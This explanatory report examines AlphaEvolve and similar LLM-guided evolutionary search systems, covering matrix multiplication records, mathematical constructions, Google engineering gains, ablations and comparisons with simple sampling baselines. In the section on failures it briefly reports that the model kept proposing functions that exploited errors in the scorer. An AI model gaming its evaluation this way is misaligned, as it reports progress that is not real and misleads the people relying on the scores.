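Scoring programs can take more compute than the model calls. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating a single program. At that rate, 5,000 programs would take 500,000 compute-hours. To save time, AlphaEvolve can use an *evaluation cascade*, a series of increasingly difficult tests in which a program must do well on each test to reach the next. If a test that took one compute-hour eliminated 90% of the 5,000 programs, the total would fall to 55,000 compute-hours. But a cascade can also discard a program that does poorly on the easy tests but would have done well on the hard ones.

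### Thousands of samples instead of millions

AlphaEvolve's predecessor was FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023. FunSearch found new solutions to the cap set problem, a question in combinatorics, and better rules for packing items into bins. It evolved a single Python function of 10 to 20 lines and needed a scorer that finished within 20 minutes on one processor. It drew millions of samples from small language models, and larger models didn't improve its results.

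AlphaEvolve can rewrite hundreds of lines in any programming language, and its scorers can run for hours on many chips at once. It needs only thousands of samples, where FunSearch needed millions, and it benefits from stronger models. This suggests that each proposal is far more useful than it was in FunSearch, but the drop in samples doesn't measure the improvement in the models alone, because the prompts and scorers also became richer. Needing fewer samples lets many more people, including evaluators, afford this kind of search, as long as they can pay for the scoring.

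The number of samples is also a poor guide to how much searching is done. In the most direct approach, the model writes a program that produces a *construction*, a specific mathematical object such as a graph or an arrangement of spheres. Each model call then yields one candidate. *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes a "search mode" in which the model instead writes a program that searches for constructions. The scorer gives this program the best construction found so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, then scores it on the best construction it finds in that time.

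A single model call can therefore produce a search program that tests millions of candidates. If 5,000 search programs each tried a million constructions, the system would test five billion, nearly all without further calls to the language model. The final result often comes from a chain of different search programs. Early ones make large improvements from a random start, and later ones refine a nearly optimal construction.

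A discovery made this way shows that Gemini can write search code that suits a problem well enough to find the answer, a skill that many researchers in computational fields use every day. Gemini did not intuit the answer or reason its way to it, and it might do badly if an evaluator asked for the construction itself.

### Multiplying 4×4 matrices

The best-known result concerns matrix multiplication, which takes up much of the computing in AI. The ordinary way to multiply two 2×2 matrices, A and B, uses eight multiplications of numbers. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. Two of his seven products are

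p₁ = a₁₁ × (b₁₂ − b₂₂)

p₂ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) × b₂₂

Their sum is a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂, which is the top-right entry of the answer. Both products are also used to compute other entries, and this reuse reduces the number of multiplications needed.

Every algorithm of this type repeatedly multiplies a weighted sum of entries from A by a weighted sum of entries from B. Each entry of the answer is a weighted sum of these products. Mathematicians describe the task as a *tensor*, a three-dimensional table of numbers that records which products of entries belong in which part of the answer. Each multiplication corresponds to a simple table called a rank-one tensor. An algorithm with r multiplications writes the full tensor as a sum of r rank-one tensors, and the smallest possible r is the tensor's *rank*.

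Finding a faster algorithm therefore means finding the right weights. For 4×4 matrices, each multiplication has 48 weights: 16 for A, 16 for B and 16 for the answer. An algorithm with 48 multiplications has 48 × 48 = 2,304 weights, which must together reproduce all 4,096 entries of the tensor exactly. The problem is ideal for an automatic scorer because such weights are very hard to find but very easy to check.

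Strassen's method also works when the entries of a matrix are themselves matrices. A 4×4 matrix is a 2×2 arrangement of 2×2 blocks, so applying the method at both levels multiplies two 4×4 matrices in 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found an algorithm that uses 48.

The saving from using one fewer multiplication grows with the size of the matrices. If an algorithm multiplies 4×4 matrices with r multiplications, applying it recursively to n×n matrices takes n^(log₄ r) multiplications when n is a power of 4. The exponent is 3 for the ordinary method (r = 64), about 2.807 for Strassen's (r = 49) and about 2.792 for the new one (r = 48). For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, the three algorithms use about 1,074 million, 282 million and 255 million multiplications, so the new one uses about 10% fewer than Strassen's. Theorists know of algorithms with exponents below 2.4, but these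 would only be faster on matrices far too large for any computer.

AlphaEvolve began with a standard optimiser, which starts from random weights, measures how far they are from reproducing the tensor, and adjusts them to reduce the error. AlphaEvolve used Gemini to improve this optimiser. The scorer ran each version on several matrix sizes from many random starting points. For each size, it recorded the fewest multiplications the version reached and the share of runs that got there. A version could score higher by reaching the old record more reliably, even if it didn't break the record. To rule out rounding errors, the scorer rounded all weights to whole or half numbers before checking the result.

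The white paper shows one of the improved optimisers, which took 15 mutations, or accepted edits. Among other changes, Gemini added random noise at several points to encourage exploration, and a penalty that pushes weights towards integers and half-integers and grows stronger during the run. Novikov and colleagues call these changes highly non-trivial. A specialist in numerical optimisation would know most of the individual ideas, but the difficulty is finding a combination that works.

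A search that needs 15 edits depends heavily on keeping partial progress. If each edit had a 1 in 100 chance of appearing in any attempt, a search that kept every improvement would need about 1,500 attempts, which is consistent with the "thousands" of samples that Novikov and colleagues mention. A single attempt that didn't build on earlier ones would have a 1 in 10^30 chance of finding all 15.

The 4×4 algorithm was one of 14 improvements. The table shows some of the sizes AlphaEvolve worked on, including two where it only matched the record.

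| Matrices multiplied | Fewest multiplications before | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| 3×3 by 3×3 | 23 | 23 |
| 3×4 by 4×6 | 56 | 54 |
| 3×4 by 4×7 | 66 | 63 |
| 4×4 by 4×4 | 49 | 48 |
| 4×5 by 5×6 | 93 | 90 |
| 5×5 by 5×5 | 93 | 93 |

### The exact claim and what came after

For 4×4 matrices of complex numbers, Novikov and colleagues claim only the first recursive algorithm with 48 multiplications. AlphaTensor, an earlier Google DeepMind system, had already reached 47 in 2022, but in arithmetic modulo 2, where 1 + 1 = 0. Mathematicians also knew other algorithms with fewer than 49 multiplications, but these cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices because they do not correspond to a sum of rank-one tensors.

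Even that claim to be first is doubtful. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, note that Igor Kaporin had announced a similar result. His paper came out in November 2024, six months before AlphaEvolve's, and used nonlinear least squares, a conventional numerical method. If the two results are equivalent in scope, Kaporin had already broken the 56-year-old record without a language model.

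AlphaEvolve's algorithm has complex numbers among its weights. It still works on matrices of real numbers, but it would be slower in practice because multiplying two complex numbers takes at least three real multiplications. Within weeks, Dumas and colleagues found a change of coordinates that turns it into an equivalent algorithm with only rational weights and the same 48 multiplications. The converted algorithm works in any number system except those where 1 + 1 = 0. The same three mathematicians later reported in *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) that Kaporin's earlier algorithm can't be converted this way, so AlphaEvolve's turned out to be more useful.

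The new algorithm is unlikely to speed up real programs soon, because a computer also has to do the additions. With these included, the fastest version by Dumas and colleagues takes about 7 × n^2.792 operations for large matrices. A 2017 version of Strassen's method, by Elaye Karstadt and Oded Schwartz, takes about 5 × n^2.807. By this count, the new algorithm does less work only when the matrices have at least several billion rows. But it has led to an improvement in numerical accuracy, which also matters. In *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026) derived a variant from it that they believe is the most accurate of all algorithms faster than the ordinary method.

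Other researchers have broken many matrix multiplication records without a language model. Their *flip graph* method starts from a correct algorithm and makes small changes that keep it correct, looking for one with fewer multiplications. *Exploring the Meta Flip Graph for Matrix Multiplication* (2025) reports that some searches started from AlphaEvolve's algorithms, but that every improvement they produced was also found another way. *Fast Matrix Multiplication in Small Formats* (2026) lists improvements for 79 matrix sizes, and *Meta Flip Graph meets Serendipitous Product* (2026) lists improvements for 207.

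The 4×4 result is thus good evidence that a system built on Gemini 2.0 could improve a standard optimiser enough to compete with specialists' best methods, though it does little to show that the problem needed a language model.

### Mathematical constructions

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to more than 50 other mathematical problems in analysis, combinatorics, number theory and geometry. The goal in each was to find a construction that is as good as possible by some numerical measure. Starting from simple or random constructions, AlphaEvolve matched the best one known in about 75% of cases, beat it in about 20%, and fell short in the remaining 5% or so.

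Many of the constructions AlphaEvolve matched are already optimal, so its success rate on problems with room for improvement is probably higher than 20%. However, the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the problems on which it made discoveries and advised on how to present them to the system, so the problems are not a random sample of open questions. The white paper does report how many problems the team tried, unlike several announcements about the Erdős problems.

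Most of the improvements are small. The *kissing number* problem asks how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size without overlapping. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593 spheres, one more than the previous record. The maximum could be as high as 868. In Erdős's minimum overlap problem, mathematicians knew that a constant was between 0.379005 and 0.380927. AlphaEvolve lowered the upper limit to 0.380924, which closed about 0.15% of the gap.

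The sphere problem also shows how much the search depends on a graded scorer. A pass-or-fail check would reject every arrangement with any overlap, however slight, leaving the search no way to measure progress. The scorer that Georgiev and colleagues describe adds up the overlaps between all pairs of spheres, so the search can improve an arrangement gradually until the total is practically zero. A short mathematical argument then proves that an exact solution exists nearby.

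Georgiev, Tao and colleagues expanded this work to 67 problems, some of which mathematicians had already solved. They reported every problem they tried, including those they attempted only briefly. AlphaEvolve again matched the best known result in most cases and improved on it in several. The larger study covers the earlier problems in more detail, so the two sets of results don't independently confirm each other.

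Setting up a problem took up to a few hours on average. Beating the published bound on one autocorrelation problem, which concerns how strongly a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself, cost a few dollars in model calls. Georgiev and colleagues say experts using conventional methods could probably have matched some of the improvements. They see scale as the main advantage, because a small team can work through dozens of problems without an expert closely supervising each one.

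A related autocorrelation problem shows how misleading it can be to stop early. The goal was to raise the lower bound on a constant that is at most 1. The best published value was 0.88922, and a quick AlphaEvolve run reached 0.8962. Boyer and Li then reached 0.901564 with conventional gradient-based methods. Georgiev and colleagues restarted AlphaEvolve for a longer run. After a few hours it also found that gradient-based methods worked well, and several hours later it reached 0.961. Judging the system by its first run would have missed about 90% of its eventual improvement over the published value.

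In AlphaEvolve's second mode, called "generalizer mode", the model writes a program that has to work for every size of a problem, and the scorer tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but the result can be a general formula. A Kakeya set in a finite field is a set of points that contains a line in every direction, and the researchers used generalizer mode to look for Kakeya sets with as few points as possible. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8 points for every prime p that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. This slightly improves the best earlier bound, which had the same first two terms.

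A construction that works on every prime in the test might still fail on others, so the formula needed a proof. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote one, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a formal proof that a computer could check. In four dimensions, the argument involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional construction was very close to one in an earlier paper. The researchers had not given it that paper, though Gemini may have seen it in training.

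### Where AlphaEvolve failed

AlphaEvolve did not reach the best known result on every problem. For Nikodym sets, which are closely related to Kakeya sets, mathematicians know how to leave out about q^1.5 of the q² points in two dimensions when the field size q is a square number. AlphaEvolve at first left out only about q × log q, which is far fewer for large q. The difference bases problem asks for a small set of whole numbers whose differences include every number from 1 to n, and AlphaEvolve couldn't improve the published bound by itself. The Kakeya needle problem asks how to overlap many thin triangles so that they cover as little area as possible. When the researchers asked for a general solution, AlphaEvolve's first programs did worse than a known construction as the number of triangles grew. In all three cases, it did much better after the researchers added a hint to the prompt.

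The first problem the team tried went badly for different reasons. The team had not yet thought of the search mode, so each model call produced only one function, and the model kept proposing functions that exploited errors in the scorer. The team believes its later methods would do better. The failure therefore reflects the team's inexperience more than the model's ability, but an outsider who saw only that experiment could not have known this.

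Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when a problem has a smooth score that small changes can improve, and that it sometimes struggles otherwise. AlphaEvolve searches for examples but does not prove that no better example exists. For instance, it can raise the lower bound on the kissing number, but the team had no way to use it to lower the upper bound of 868.

Overall, they judge that AlphaEvolve excels at finding constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had found because the right combination of standard ideas would have taken too much time and effort to find. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that require deep new insights. This seems fair, given how close many of the results are to earlier work. But a great deal of useful research, perhaps especially machine-learning engineering, consists of patiently combining known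 ideas, so a system with only this ability could still speed up AI development.

The judgement also dates from 2025 and concerns one method. GPT-6 Astra has since disproved a 1931 Erdős conjecture by writing a formal proof, a kind of task AlphaEvolve was not designed for.

### Faster code for Google

Novikov and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve on four engineering problems at Google. The results had to work in real systems, where even a small gain is valuable because the code runs so often.

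The oldest result concerns Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. A machine can run out of memory while much of its processor sits idle, and that capacity is then stranded. AlphaEvolve looked for a formula to rank the machines that could take a job. Let c be the share of a machine's free processor capacity that the job would use, and m the share of its free memory. The formula it found gives each machine the score

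−(c + m + m/c + c/m)

and Borg sends the job to the machine with the highest score, subject to some other objectives. The last two terms are smallest when c and m are equal, so the formula favours machines on which the job uses up processor and memory at the same rate. For example, a machine where the job would take half of each scores −3. One where it would take 20% of the processor and 80% of the memory scores −5.25, because the job would leave a lot of processor capacity with little memory to go with it.

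Google tested the formula in a simulator on recent workloads that the search had not used, then introduced it across its data centres, where measurements confirmed that it recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's total computing capacity. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that by May 2025 the formula had been in use for over a year. An early version of AlphaEvolve must therefore have found it before Google released Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, so an even weaker model was enough. The formula is one line of arithmetic, and much of the credit must go to the engineers who saw that such a formula could matter and built a simulator to test it.

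The second result is a faster matrix multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel splits large matrices into tiles, and the best tile size depends on the shape of the matrices and on many details of the chip. Engineers had written rules for choosing the size, and AlphaEvolve searched for better ones, scoring them by the kernel's actual running time on Google's TPU chips. The search used half of the matrix shapes that came up in practice, and Google kept the other half for testing. The work took days instead of months, and the new rules made the kernel 23% faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

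This comparison is more demanding than the one in METR's kernel study, which started from unoptimised code. But AlphaEvolve had the narrower task of choosing tile sizes. It didn't change the kernel's mathematical operations, so it couldn't produce a kernel that gave wrong answers.

AlphaEvolve directly changed the code of FlashAttention, a widely used kernel for the attention step in language models. It edited low-level instructions that a compiler had already optimised, for one configuration that Google uses to run a model on GPUs. This made the kernel 32% faster and the steps before and after it 15% faster. The scorer compared outputs on random inputs, and human experts then confirmed that the final version was correct for all possible inputs. The white paper doesn't say whether other configurations would gain as much.

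The fourth result is the weakest. AlphaEvolve found unnecessary bits in an arithmetic circuit for a future TPU, and the chip's designers confirmed that removing them was safe, but Google's existing design software also detected the inefficiency at a later stage.

### How much Gemini sped up its own training

Novikov and colleagues describe AlphaEvolve's kernel result as a case of Gemini optimising its own training process.

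A kernel that runs 23% faster finishes the same work in 1/1.23, or about 81.3%, of the time, which saves 18.7%. Let f be the share of Gemini's training time that the kernel took up before the change. If the whole 1% saving came from this kernel, then

f × 0.187 = 0.01

which gives f ≈ 0.053. The kernel took up about 5% of training time. (If "23% speedup" means that the running time fell by 23%, f is about 4.3%.) The estimate is rough, because 23% is an average over many matrix shapes and some shapes come up more often than others.

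By the same arithmetic, training would be only about 5% shorter even if the kernel took no time. To gain more, AlphaEvolve would have to improve other parts of the training process, many of which may be harder to score.

AI did speed up its own development, but only slightly. A 100-day training run would finish one day earlier. Halving the training time would take 69 improvements of this size, and later ones would probably be harder to find. Training is also only one part of developing a model, alongside experiments, data collection and decisions about what to build. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say that each round of improvement takes months.

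Saving engineers' time may matter more than saving computing. If engineers can tune a kernel in days instead of months, they can tune many more kernels or work on harder problems. The white paper gives no figures for how much this sped up Google's research overall, or for how long people spent preparing each search.

### Google's later results

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), a post from May 2026, describes a year of further use. The table lists some of the results.

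| Application | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Rules for what to keep in a computer's cache | Two days of work instead of months |
| Spanner, Google's database | 20% less excess data written to storage |
| Compilers | Software takes up nearly 9% less storage |
| Correcting errors in DNA sequencing | 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants |
| Planning power flow in electricity grids | A model finds workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14% |
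| Quantum circuits for simulating molecules | Error ten times lower than with conventional optimisation |
| Klarna, a payments company | One of its largest AI models trains twice as fast |
| FM Logistic, a logistics company | Routes 10.4% more efficient |

Google engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist for AI, says in the post that it proposed an efficient and very counterintuitive circuit, now part of the next generation of chips. That would be a much stronger result than the removal of unnecessary bits in 2025, but the post doesn't give the circuit's savings in power or space.

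The post is Google's own selection of successes from a product it sells. It leaves out how many attempts failed, what the searches cost and which models they used. Several of the results come from customers, whose earlier code is hard to judge. Differences in the quality of the earlier code probably explain much of the gap between Klarna, whose model trains twice as fast, and Gemini, where the gain was 1%. Google's engineers had presumably already made most of the easier improvements. The post gives no new figure for Gemini's training time, so there is no public evidence that AlphaEvolve's contribution to Google's own models has grown beyond that 1%.

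Access to this kind of search has grown quickly. Similar open-source systems, such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, appeared in 2025. *AlphaEvolve on Google Cloud* (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria, 2025) announced a private preview for selected customers in December 2025, and Google made the service generally available in July 2026. Anyone with a suitable scorer and enough money for computing can now run such a search without building the scaffold.

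## How much of a discovery belongs to the model

AlphaEvolve's discoveries depended on Gemini to propose code, a search procedure to choose which programs to build on, people to set up the problem, and the evolved programs themselves to run many calculations that each took little compute. Researchers can test how much a result depends on one of these by removing or weakening it while keeping everything else the same, which is called an *ablation*.

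Ablations can't divide the credit for a discovery into percentages. If a search finds nothing without the model and nothing without the scorer, both were necessary. Measuring how much worse one part could be before the search fails is more useful. If a very simple loop does as well as an elaborate system, the system's ability didn't come from its added complexity.

### AlphaEvolve's own ablations

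Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, the search for matrix multiplication algorithms and the kissing number problem. On both, they tried removing evolution, so that Gemini always received the same starting program instead of earlier successes. They also tried removing the background information from the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone, they tried replacing the mixture of models with a single small one, allowing changes only to the function that measures the optimiser's error, and switching off a feature that lets the model write additions to its own prompts.

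Every change made the results clearly worse. However, each version had only three runs, enough to detect a large effect but too few to rank the components reliably. The scores are averages over many matrix sizes or dimensions, so we can't tell from them whether the small model alone would still have found the 4×4 algorithm with 48 multiplications. No version replaced the model with random edits, which would have been the most direct test of what Gemini contributed.

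People sometimes contributed to the code as well. For some matrix sizes, Novikov and colleagues got better results after adding their own ideas to the starting program, such as randomness in the evaluation. They got the 4×4 result without these additions.

### Cheap and expensive models

Georgiev and colleagues compared two models more carefully on one of the autocorrelation problems. The expensive model cost about 15 times as much per input token as the cheap one and 30 times as much per output token. In 50 runs with the cheap model and 20 with the expensive one, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls to do equally well. If the calls were of similar length, the cheap model's total cost was roughly 7% to 13% of the expensive model's.

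The gap tended to be wider on harder problems. On Nikodym sets, the cheap model never found the most elaborate constructions. Both results fit what repeated attempts would produce, since a model that succeeds half as often can make up the difference with twice as many attempts, but one that almost never succeeds would need far more. A larger budget can therefore replace a better model on easy problems, but often not on hard ones.

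Georgiev and colleagues also noticed that runs using only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used cheap ones too. They suspect that the cheap models' proposals, though worse on average, add variety. This is another reason not to judge a model's usefulness in a search by its average output.

### Simple search against ShinkaEvolve

Novikov and colleagues compared AlphaEvolve with versions of itself. Comparing an elaborate system with a very simple one that uses similar models is a better test of the search procedure. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) makes this comparison for ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's open-source counterpart to AlphaEvolve. ShinkaEvolve keeps several populations of programs, selects parent programs for both quality and variety, and uses several models.

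They tested two simple methods:

- Independent sampling asks the model for a complete program many times and keeps the best one.
- Sequential sampling asks for 20 programs, picks three at random from those that ran successfully, and adds them and their scores to the next prompt. After ten rounds it starts again from nothing.

Neither method favours high-scoring programs during the search. The score matters only at the end, when the researchers pick the best result.

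Each of the three methods had a budget of $20 per problem for nine problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper. All three used Gemini 2.5 models, whose training data ended in January 2025, so the models could not have memorised AlphaEvolve's answers. The methods also used the same prompts, which contained very little expert knowledge. The table shows the best result on each problem.

| Problem (better direction) | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
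|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation (lower) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | 0.3809 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Spacing of 16 points (lower) | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
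| Heilbronn triangles (higher) | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

Across the nine problems, independent sampling beat ShinkaEvolve on two, tied on two and lost on five. Sequential sampling won four, tied two and lost three. Each problem had only one ShinkaEvolve run, because running all three methods cost over $70 each time. These counts are too small to show that the simple methods are better, but ShinkaEvolve's extra machinery brought no clear advantage at this budget.

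The comparison is unlikely to be biased against ShinkaEvolve, because Risi works at Sakana AI and the team adjusted some of ShinkaEvolve's settings after finding that it wasn't competitive with the defaults. The simple methods were also faster, taking one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because many of their programs can run at the same time.

Sequential sampling also matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems, although AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert help. So $20 and a model one generation newer were enough to match some of AlphaEvolve's mathematical discoveries.

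Gideoni and colleagues found a similar pattern on practical tasks. On ten hard optimisation problems, with 50 programs per method, both simple methods, independent and sequential sampling, beat ShinkaEvolve on eight. On ten Kaggle machine-learning competitions, with 24 hours and one GPU for each, sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six, but independent sampling matched or beat it on only two. Both simple methods also needed an extra step in which the model repaired its programs, because first attempts almost never ran. Feedback from earlier attempts mattered more in these competitions, which are closer to everyday machine-learning research than the mathematical problems are.

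Gideoni and colleagues expect these results to hold with larger budgets. They point to later work by Tsoukalas and colleagues, who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment searching for formal proofs and also found that a very simple pipeline was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

### The kissing number exception

The simple methods failed most clearly on the kissing number in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve reached 593 spheres, one more than the earlier record of 592, while both simple methods stopped at 438.

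Gideoni and colleagues had expected the kissing number problem to be difficult. Models often start by writing out an arrangement of spheres directly instead of extending a known one, and an arrangement written this way needs many rounds of improvement. Evolution should help with this, and removing it did worsen the kissing number results in ablations by Novikov and colleagues. But ShinkaEvolve, which also uses evolution, reached only 402.

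Evolution alone therefore can't explain AlphaEvolve's success. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget, its researchers had built a scorer that rewarded partial progress, and each search program could start from the best arrangement found so far. No experiment has measured the effect of each advantage separately. But anyone who tested Gemini 2.5 on this problem with $20 would have concluded that the model was hopeless at it, whichever of the three methods they used.

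### Keeping only the best program

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) tests a method between independent sampling and full evolution. In Hill Sampling, a model generates many edits to one program, typically 512 at a time. If the best edited program scores at least as high as the current one, it becomes the starting point for the next round. The method keeps no other programs and has no special mechanism for maintaining variety.

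The models were small, with 20 to 32 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. The table shows the best results from September 2026 and how many programs the model had proposed by the time it found each one.

| Problem (better direction) | Model | AlphaEvolve | Hill Sampling | Programs proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | gpt-oss-20b | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 7,168 |
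| Erdős minimum overlap (lower) | Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.380923 | 0.380898 | 35,840 |
| Sums and differences of sets (higher) | OLMo-3.1-32B | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1,024 |

Small models with their weights unchanged beat AlphaEvolve on two of the three problems. On the Erdős problem, they improved on AlphaEvolve's bound by several times as much as AlphaEvolve had improved on the previous record. This took 12 hours on eight H100 chips. Beck and colleagues weren't trying to minimise the number of samples, and they used many more than the "thousands" that AlphaEvolve needs, so this is partly another case of a large sampling budget making up for a weaker model.

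The results also help explain why evolution mattered in AlphaEvolve's ablations but seemed not to in the ShinkaEvolve comparison. On circle packing, only versions of Hill Sampling reached the top score, and repeated edits to the original program did worse. Building on earlier success can therefore be important, but one saved program may be enough. On the Erdős problem, Beck and colleagues tried adding larger pools, separate populations, deliberately varied examples and the output of each program, but none gave a significant advantage. They ran most of these tests on the problem that needs the fewest rounds of improvement, so a varied pool may still help in longer searches, where a single line of programs has more time to get stuck.

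Other researchers are less sure that one simple method is always best. Beck and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gupta and colleagues, who compared many systems for automated discovery and found that none was always best. Gupta and colleagues recommend switching between methods during a search, though none of their systems matched AlphaEvolve's scores.

### Hints from people

The search can only use what people give it, and small changes to a prompt can have large effects. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for circle packing gives the best known total, 2.635, suggests using circles of different sizes with larger ones near the centre, and names a software package for adjusting the radii. Gideoni and colleagues ran ShinkaEvolve three times with this prompt and three times with a minimal one. ShinkaEvolve reached its best known result in all three runs with the standard prompt, but in only one of three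 with the minimal one.

Six runs are weak evidence. If four of them were going to succeed whatever the prompt, there would be a one in five chance that all three runs with the expert prompt were among those four. But the same prompt made the simple methods worse, with independent sampling falling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that the prompt's writers had watched ShinkaEvolve fail and added advice to correct its mistakes. A prompt written for one system can make that system look more capable than it is in a comparison with another.

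The Nikodym experiment by Georgiev and colleagues is more surprising because the hint gave so little information. In its first run, AlphaEvolve left out only about q × log q of the q² points. In a second run, the researchers told it that a construction leaving out about q^1.5 was possible, without describing one. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions that left out a fixed fraction of q^1.5 points, and eventually several that left out the full number. For q = 10,201, ignoring constant factors, the number of points left out rises from about 94,000 to over a million.

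The hint gave AlphaEvolve a target but no method, so the construction came from the model and the search. Gemini may have recalled a published solution once it knew one existed. Either way, the weights hadn't changed, so the model already had this ability in the first run, and one sentence was enough to bring it out. Nobody can honestly give such a hint about an open problem, since nobody knows whether a better answer exists. But a researcher can name an ambitious target, as in the prompts for Hill Sampling.

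Other hints contain more of the answer. Georgiev and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve ideas from a relevant paper and asked it to reproduce a complicated construction, which it did after a few hundred iterations. They also observed that AlphaEvolve always did much better when the user was an expert in the problem, and that it tends to make the most of the advice it receives while keeping the general idea. They give no counts to support these observations, but their examples are consistent with them.

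Sometimes people improved on the system's idea instead. In three dimensions, AlphaEvolve built Nikodym sets from complicated surfaces that were hard to analyse. The mathematicians replaced these with simpler surfaces and used a more probabilistic argument, and their construction beat the best one known. AlphaEvolve's version was a useful starting point, but crediting AlphaEvolve with the discovery would leave out the step that produced the record.

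### Who chose the search space

Whoever sets up a search also decides which solutions it can find. Gideoni and colleagues tested this effect on the uncertainty inequality, a problem about how soon a function and its Fourier transform can both stop being negative. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods had all lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, which suggests that 0.3521 was close to the best possible result in that search space.

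The search space was narrow because every candidate was a combination of the first four members of a family of polynomials, as in the paper that had first set the record. Gideoni and colleagues allowed eight members and rescaled them to avoid numerical errors. All three methods then reached 0.3482 with the same $20 budget. The new formulation improved the bound by 0.0039, about 20 times the gain from searching within the old one.

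They call the search space more important than the search algorithm, and on this problem it clearly was. Their other evidence is less convincing because it comes from making the search space smaller, and a strict limit on the solutions naturally limits the score too. For example, when no circle could have a radius above 0.1, all three methods packed the circles equally badly, with a total of 2.514.

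A poor choice by people can also hide what a model can do. In the problem of sums and differences, the goal is to find a set of whole numbers with many different differences but few different sums. The starting program that Beck and colleagues used searched only numbers below 250, while the best known sets can span a range of millions. Hill Sampling found its best set after two rounds and made no further progress. Its score of 1.1095 matches ShinkaEvolve's to four decimal places.

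Beck and colleagues describe this as about 95% of AlphaEvolve's score, which makes the failure look smaller than it was. The score is

1 + log(number of differences ÷ number of sums) ÷ log(2 × largest number + 1)

so a set with equally many sums and differences already scores 1. Measured from there, Hill Sampling achieved only 69% of AlphaEvolve's gain. In a later run, Beck and colleagues removed the starting program and told the model that the known solution is sparse and very large. That run reached about 93% of the gain. They also changed the model and gave each program more time, so the hint may not deserve all the credit.

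None of these experiments tests whether a model could choose a better search space. The scorer for the uncertainty inequality accepted only one kind of candidate, so Gemini could not propose using more polynomials, although that seems a fairly obvious thing to try. The set-up left the choice of search space to people, which is why Gideoni and colleagues say that current systems carry out only a "confined" kind of open-ended search.

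### Cheap computation

A program written by a model can try millions of candidates without another model call, and some of the credit for a discovery belongs to this computation. Georgiev and colleagues say they introduced AlphaEvolve's search mode to make use of it. When candidates are quick to score, ordinary brute-force methods can test so many that a language model proposing one at a time may never catch up. The researchers got much better results when they asked for search programs instead of finished constructions.

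Beck and colleagues also found that raising the time limit for each program from the usual five seconds to 20 improved the results, in some cases by a large amount. An evaluator who counts only model calls or tokens would treat the two searches as using the same amount of computing, even though the one with the longer limit can use up to four times as much to run each program.

The opposite test keeps the lightweight computation and removes the language model. *Evolutionary Discovery of Bivariate Bicycle Codes with LLM-Guided Search* (Cruz-Benito, Cross and colleagues, 2026) reports one such test, run at IBM as part of a search for quantum error-correcting codes. Such a code protects k units of quantum information, called logical qubits, by spreading them over n physical qubits. Its *distance*, d, is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the stored information without detection.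 A good code has a large k and a large d.

Their system used language models to evolve programs that generate codes. For comparison, they also ran random search and two versions of a *genetic algorithm*, an older technique that improves solutions through random changes and selection. One version edited the codes directly. The other edited the same kind of program as the language models did, but with mechanical changes such as altering a number or copying a block. Each code is defined on a rectangular grid. For each method, the table shows the sum of the largest k found on each of eight grids, which give codes with n = 144, 288 or 360.

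| Method | Codes evaluated | Sum of the largest k |
|---|---|---|
| Starting program written by people | 21,962 | 276 |
| Random search | 80,000 | 299 |
| Genetic algorithm editing codes | 80,000 | 703 |
| Genetic algorithm editing programs | 14,000 | 1,037 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 213,216 | 704 |
| Three larger models, small population | 15,690 | 464 |
| Three larger models, large population | 49,699 | 704 |

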